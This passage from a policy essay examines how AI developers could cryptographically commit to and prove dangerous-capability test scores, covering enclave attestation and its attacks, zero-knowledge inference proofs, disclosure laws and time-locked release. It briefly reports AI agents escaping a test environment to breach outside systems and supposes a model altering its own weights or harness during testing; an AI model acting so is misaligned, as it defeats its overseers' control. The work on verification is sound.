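Attackers with physical access to the machine are a further risk. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the H100's attestation does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. From machines with Intel TDX, they extracted signing keys that would let an attacker forge attestations without the chip maker's help.

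A single H100 is also far too small for the largest models, which have over a trillion weights. These models would need many processors with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. They also speculate that if a model altered its own weights or harness during a test, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. But the hashes they describe record software as it loads, so detecting later changes would require further measurements.

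### Proving a score without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the chip's signature with mathematics. Such a proof convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, and a range proof is a simple example. Here the statement would be that

s = the number of tasks t for which G(t, F(W, t, r)) = 1,

where W is the model's weights, F is the computation that turns a task into an answer, r is the random numbers used in generating the answer, and G is the grading program. The weights, the tasks and the score s would all stay hidden behind published commitments.

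Readers can check such a statement without repeating the computation because random checks are very likely to catch arithmetic errors. Most of F is multiplication of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that A × B = C. A reader can pick a random column of numbers v and check whether A × (B × v) equals C × v, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a prime p and even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

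Practical systems use more elaborate checks based on the same principle. The developer commits to the weights and every intermediate result before learning the random numbers, and the reader needs a short proof instead of the matrices.

Language models are hard to handle this way because they normally calculate with rounded decimals. Their results can change slightly with the hardware or the order of additions, and a slight change can produce a different word, which can alter the rest of the text. The developer therefore has to replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and a set rule for every rounding step.

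### How large a model such proofs can handle

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for smaller models that covers more of each reply.

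| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Proof size | 18.8 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | About 20 seconds | About 20 seconds |
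| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| What one proof covers | One token by default | Every token of the reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The relative overheads use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Both systems are still a big advance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

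Each system proves that a model gave a certain reply to a certain prompt, but neither proves a score yet. Someone would still have to hide the prompts and replies and add the grading program to the proof.

Proving the answers would be practical for some tests. FlashProve could prove the answers to 200 multiple-choice questions in about half an hour on one H100, if each question is shorter than 1,024 tokens and each answer is a single token. In the cyber test, the model may write thousands of tokens per task, and by default each token would need its own proof, which takes about nine seconds. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It does not check random sampling at all, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete.

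Sable does cover sampling and the point at which a reply stops. Proving 1,000 attempts of 16,384 tokens each would take one processor about 4.6 days and cost under $300 at the GPU prices Solberg uses. But the AI Security Institute allows models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in some cyber tests, about 150 times as many. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. He therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

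The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. In Solberg's tests on two models, it scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 on a mathematics test. A gap of that size on the 200 cyber tasks would be about three tasks, which could lower a score from 41 solved tasks to 38, below the threshold.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such proofs cover a stand-in for the model that customers use. Song's alternative leaves the original model unchanged and proves that a random sample of its calculations is correct to within rounding error. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes about 450 seconds.

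Song designed this method to catch providers that save money by secretly using a cheaper model. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in a reply and still pass. That tolerance is much too loose for a test score, because one altered token in the hidden string turns a solved task into a failed one. A developer that falsified 2% of the tokens would pass 105 random token checks with probability 0.98^105, or about 12%. If it could retry in private, it would need about eight attempts on average to pass. Song explicitly states that the system is not meant to prevent such small changes.

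Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore realistic for short tests of models that can run in whole-number arithmetic. For a long cyber test of a frontier model, only an enclave looks practical now, despite the trust it requires.

### Combining the parts

In 2025, Balan and colleagues proposed linking commitments and proofs across an AI model's whole life cycle. They knew of no complete implementation. The procedure below applies their idea to the test of 200 tasks. Its parts exist separately, but nobody appears to have combined them.

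1. The developer commits to its model, including the software that runs it, and to its test plan with the 20% threshold. The evaluator commits to the 200 tasks. Both enter their commitments in a numbered register and get timestamps.
2. A randomness beacon publishes a number. The test plan fixes how to derive from it all the random numbers the model will use in its 1,000 attempts.
3. The enclave sends the register a signed notice that the test is starting, and continues only when it has a receipt. It then checks the model, plan and tasks against their commitments, runs the attempts and grades them.
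4. The enclave chooses a nonce and commits to the score. It signs a statement linking this commitment to the other three and sends it to the register. Once it has a receipt, it gives the score and the nonce to both the developer and the evaluator.
5. At release, the developer opens the score, or publishes a range proof first if the enclave used a Pedersen commitment.

The order of these steps matters because whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. If the enclave gave the developer the score first, the developer could stop an unwelcome result from reaching the register. The notice in step 3 also lets readers see when a developer has abandoned a test.

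The beacon's number makes it harder to repeat the test until the score is low enough. With the same model, tasks and random numbers, a second run should give the same answers. This works only if the software always rounds the same way and the practice systems behave identically each time.

The pilot only had to send prompts and collect answers, but in the cyber test the model attacks small practice computer systems. If these ran on the developer's ordinary machines, the developer could secretly make them harder to break into. To prevent this, the practice systems would have to run in the same enclave, or in others that can also produce attestations.

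With this procedure, a developer whose model solved 43 tasks could no longer commit to a score of 39 without forging the attestation or breaking into the enclave. The evaluator also has the score and the nonce, so the developer could not keep the result secret by claiming to have lost them.

### Earlier runs and the released model

The enclave can attest only to the computations it runs, so it cannot rule out that the developer ran the test privately beforehand or submitted the lowest-scoring of several model versions.

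Readers also need to know that the tested model is the one customers get. A proposal from August 2026 would have developers publish an identity hash in the name of every deployed version, so that even a silent update would change the name. Developers would record their safety tests in an enclave, with complete transcripts. They would also place the model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. After the release, anyone could check the hash and rerun the tests.

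Before that release, a customer could not tell whether the model answering its questions matched the published hash. The developer could test a weak model, publish its hash, and serve a stronger one under the same name. FlashProve addresses this problem by letting a customer check a reply against the provider's commitment to its model. A provider could also serve the model from an enclave and give customers the enclave's attestation.

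Even an honest developer might struggle to keep the hashes the same, because compressing the weights to save memory changes the hash, and so does a small correction after the test. The hash does not show whether such a change affected the model's abilities, so the developer would have to repeat the test or explain why the old score still applied. A hash of the weights also leaves out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the safeguards around the model. Song's commitment includes the hidden prompts and the number format as well as the weights, so it is a better basis for an identity hash.

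### Whether the test measures the danger

An attested score can still come from a poor test. MLCommons warns that doing well on AILuminate means only that the benchmark found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. Its experts wrote the prompts instead of collecting real ones, and results vary considerably with the choice of prompts.

AILuminate also differs from the cyber test in that it measures how a model responds to harmful requests. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out. If the developer left those refusals switched on during the 200 tasks, the model could score close to zero, and the enclave would correctly attest to that score. The test plan therefore has to require a version without them, just as the AI Security Institute disabled the Astra models' cyber safeguards. The developer then needs a separate hash for the released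 version, and evidence that the two versions differ only in their safeguards.

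## Regulators: what they may see before the reveal, and who can force it

If the developer publishes a hash on 1 March and releases the model on 1 June, a regulator that has only the hash knows no more about the test results between those dates than a rival does. Whether the law lets the developer withhold the hashed file from the regulator during that time depends on where the developer offers the model and what the file contains.

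### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers that sign it must give two documents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

The first is a safety framework, which sets out risk tiers, which work like thresholds, and the safeguards for each tier. It also estimates when the developer will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so developers already have to make a kind of forecast under the code. The developer has to approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business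 days of approval. The office should therefore have the tiers about a week before release.

The second document, the model report, contains all evaluation results relevant to the model's major risks, an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer can redact only what national security law requires. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, without commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken the safeguards.

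A hash satisfies neither duty, because the office must be able to read the documents. But the code lets the developer keep a score private between the test and the release, and a commitment could bind the developer to that score in the meantime. It would also be useful during the 15-day delay, when customers already have the model and the developer could still edit the results.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies more on publication. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A summary does not have to include a score. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and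 justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a model's use inside the company. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill moved these assessments out of the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

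A hash is not a summary, so it would not satisfy SB 53 either, but it could make the redactions more trustworthy. A developer that removes a score from its published report could replace it with a commitment to the full text. If a court or the attorney general later obtained the text, they could use the hash to check whether it was the original.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, and the grounds for redaction are much the same. Developers send their quarterly summaries on internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A hash would fail here for the same reason as in California. But a developer could commit to its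 threshold now, before the duty begins, and open the commitment in its first New York report. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

None of the three texts appears to require a developer to tell a regulator promptly when an unreleased model crosses a threshold in a private test. In California, the result could take three months to reach the state, and would reach it only if the developer had assessed the risk of using the model internally.

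### The federal proposals

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A hash could not support an application, because the regulator would have to judge the results. A commitment could still show that the developer had fixed its threshold and test plan before it applied.
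- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), included independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor cannot assess a hash, but could use one to check that the plan it receives is the plan the developer wrote before testing.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, who could read the file itself. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also promises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and developers could use commitments in the meantime.

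### Should a regulator have to wait?

The developer's strongest argument for secrecy is that anything it tells a regulator may leak to the attackers and rivals it is hiding the file from. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A regulator's staff could do the same when they change jobs.

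Governments also get hacked. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents breached Australian government websites. An office that stored every developer's attack tasks would be a tempting target, and a leak would both ruin the tests and help attackers.

Early reporting could also give developers a reason to test late, or without drawing out the model's full ability, if every preliminary score went straight to an office that could block the release. Letting developers seal early results until release would weaken that incentive.

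However, a hash gives regulators no advance warning of what a model can do. Belfield argues that if governments are told a model's expected capabilities in advance, they can prepare their cyber defences and testers can reserve time to evaluate it. Testers need that notice. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regulator could also compare a readable forecast with the computing power and data that went into the model, and ask questions if the forecast seemed inconsistent with them. Belfield adds that governments taken by surprise may overreact, so developers have their own reasons to give notice.

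A model can also do harm before its release, so a regulator that waits until then may act too late. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told US senators that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Goyal and colleagues describe one case in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI did not have to report the breach because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly.

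The arguments for secrecy are strongest for the test tasks and details of the model, but a regulator can often inspect these without taking a copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and access logs, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. The case for keeping a bare result secret, such as 43 out of 200, is much weaker. A developer can reasonably hide it from rivals for a few months, but should tell the regulator as soon as it knows. If the worry is that disclosure would discourage testing, making the tests compulsory is a better solution than secrecy.

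### When the developer will not open

Suppose no regulator has the file. The developer commits to a threshold of 40 and then to a result of 43, releases the model anyway, and never publishes the nonces. Both commitments are binding, but the mathematics doesn't force the developer to open them, and nobody else can open them. Some of Anthropic's vulnerability reports are already past their deadlines, and those are far less embarrassing than a crossed threshold would be.

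The simplest way to make developers open their commitments is a deadline with a penalty, provided someone is willing and able to enforce it. SB 53 could create such a deadline because it requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer's framework promised to open every commitment on the day of release, California's attorney general could sue if the developer failed to do so. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and even the smallest of these developers takes in more than that in a day. A developer can also change its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later. A large deposit that the developer forfeits if it misses the date would be a better deterrent.

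Readers can also assume that a developer that stays silent has the worst possible score. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this can lead developers to disclose. Suppose several developers have committed to scores and can open them at no cost. Those with the lowest scores open first to show that their models are safe. Readers then think worse of the rest, so the next-lowest open too, and this continues until only the developer with the highest score has no reason to open its own.

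The argument is weaker if developers have innocent reasons for silence. Suppose one model in five crosses the threshold, and the developers of those models never open their results. If 5% of the other developers stay silent because they lost a nonce or cancelled a model, the probability that a model with an unopened result crossed the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. If 30% of them stay silent, the probability falls to 45%.

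A regulator can avoid this estimate by announcing beforehand that it will treat every unopened result as a threshold crossing and require the full safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a milder rule for scientific papers, under which nobody can conclude that a model is "below threshold" from a claim whose evidence cannot be reviewed, even in confidence. Neither rule requires anyone to hold a copy of the file, but both depend on people acting when evidence is withheld.

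### A copy or a split key

A regulator or auditor that holds the file and nonce can open the commitment without the developer's help. The developer then has to trust the holder not to leak them, and the public has to trust the holder not to lose them and to publish on time. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so many developers will soon have an auditor that could hold the file and nonce. But an auditor that the developer pays may be reluctant to embarrass it, and a regulator may not be free to publish. California exempts the confidential summaries from its public records law, and the EU code promises to protect confidential information. The developer should therefore sign a permission to publish when it hands over the file and nonce.

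A holder with the nonce can also do more damage than an ordinary leaker. The developer can deny a rumour that the model solved 43 tasks, but a rival who has the file and the nonce can check the rumour against the public hash.

Splitting the secret among several holders means that no single holder has to be trusted. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the developer wants any two of three holders to be able to recover the score of 43. It picks a random number, say 17, and gives holder number i the value 43 + 17i, keeping only the remainder on division by a prime such as 101. The three shares are 60, 77 and 94. The first and third holders can together recover the random number, (94 − 60) / 2 = 17, and then the score, 60 − 17 = 43. The first holder alone learns nothing about the score, because every possible score gives a share of 60 for exactly one choice of the random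 number.

The developer could still hand out shares that do not match its public commitment. Pedersen designed his commitment scheme to prevent this. The developer publishes C = g^s h^r, its usual commitment to the score s, and D = g^a h^b, a commitment to the random slope a. Holder i receives s + ai and r + bi and checks that

g^(s + ai) h^(r + bi) = C × D^i.

If the check succeeds for all three, any two of them can recover both s and r and open the commitment without the developer's help. This arrangement fails if two holders collude before the reveal date or if two are unavailable that day. With five holders and three needed to open the commitment, it would survive two leaks or two losses.

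### Encryption that unlocks on a date

The developer can avoid choosing holders by locking the file in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described such puzzles in 1996. The developer multiplies two secret primes to get n and encrypts the file with a key derived from the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. The developer can take a shortcut to this remainder because it knows the primes. Outsiders have to start with 2 and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after each squaring. Extra computers barely help them because each squaring needs the result of the last.

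With n = 77 and t = 10, an outsider starts from 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The developer knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so it can divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep only the remainder, 4. It then computes 2^4 = 16 directly. A real puzzle might use a t in the trillions.

A puzzle like this can contain nonsense, and nobody would find out until they had solved it. In a timed commitment, which Dan Boneh and Moni Naor introduced in 2000, the developer proves at the start that solving the puzzle will recover the committed value.

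It is hard to predict how long the computation will take. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle that he expected to last 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor. Whoever has the fastest hardware also reads the file first, and that could well be a rival of the developer.

A randomness beacon can provide a more reliable date. The League of Entropy, a group of universities, companies and other organisations, runs a beacon called drand that publishes a joint signature every few seconds. A developer can encrypt a file today so that anyone can unlock it once drand publishes the signature for a chosen future moment. The developer has to trust that more than half of the members will not work together to produce that signature early, and the public has to trust that enough members will still be running the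 beacon when the date arrives. The signatures use elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could also unlock the file early.

Neither method can delay opening the file until an event such as a release. If the developer postpones the launch, the file opens anyway, and nobody can extend the lock, even if someone discovers a flaw that makes publication dangerous. Timed encryption therefore suits a threshold, a score and their nonces, but not attack tasks.

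### An arrangement for the 200 tasks

The developer can warn the regulator early and still keep the numbers from its rivals. In the following schedule, the developer plans to release its model on 1 June.

1. On 1 March the developer writes a file containing the 20% threshold, its forecast of 18.7% and the test plan. The plan identifies the 200 tasks only by their hashes, each made with its own nonce. The developer sends the file and its nonce to the regulator and posts the file's hash on the public register. The regulator recomputes the hash and signs a dated receipt.
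2. On 10 April the model solves 43 tasks. The developer sends the regulator a second file with this result the same day, and registers its hash. It does this after every test, so the new entry does not reveal that the model crossed the threshold.
3. Until the release, the regulator can inspect the tasks on the developer's premises, bring in its own testers, warn the national cyber agency, and check that the promised safeguards work.
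4. On 1 June the developer publishes both files, their nonces and the regulator's receipts.

| Date | Rivals know | The public knows | The regulator knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A cyber test is coming | The developer has fixed a plan | The threshold, the forecast and the plan |
| 10 April | The test has produced a result | The developer has fixed a result | The model solved 43 tasks and crossed the threshold |
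| April and May | Whatever they can guess from new safeguards | The same | Whether the safeguards are ready |
| 1 June | The threshold, forecast, plan and score | The same, and that neither file has changed since its registration | That the public has the files it received |

If the developer publishes nothing on 1 June, the regulator publishes its copies a week later, under the permission the developer signed in March. The permission also sets a final date, say 1 December, in case the developer postpones or cancels the release. If the developer does not trust the regulator to keep the nonces safe, it could let the regulator read the files and then split the nonces among three holders. The public could ask for a second copy, locked with drand until 1 December, in case the regulator does not publish. The regulator would need the random numbers used in the encryption so that it could repeat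 the encryption and confirm that the locked copy was genuine.

The regulator could still learn of the crossing on 10 April and do nothing for seven weeks, and it might have no choice if it lacks the power to delay a release. But its signed receipt for the second file would show the public when it found out.
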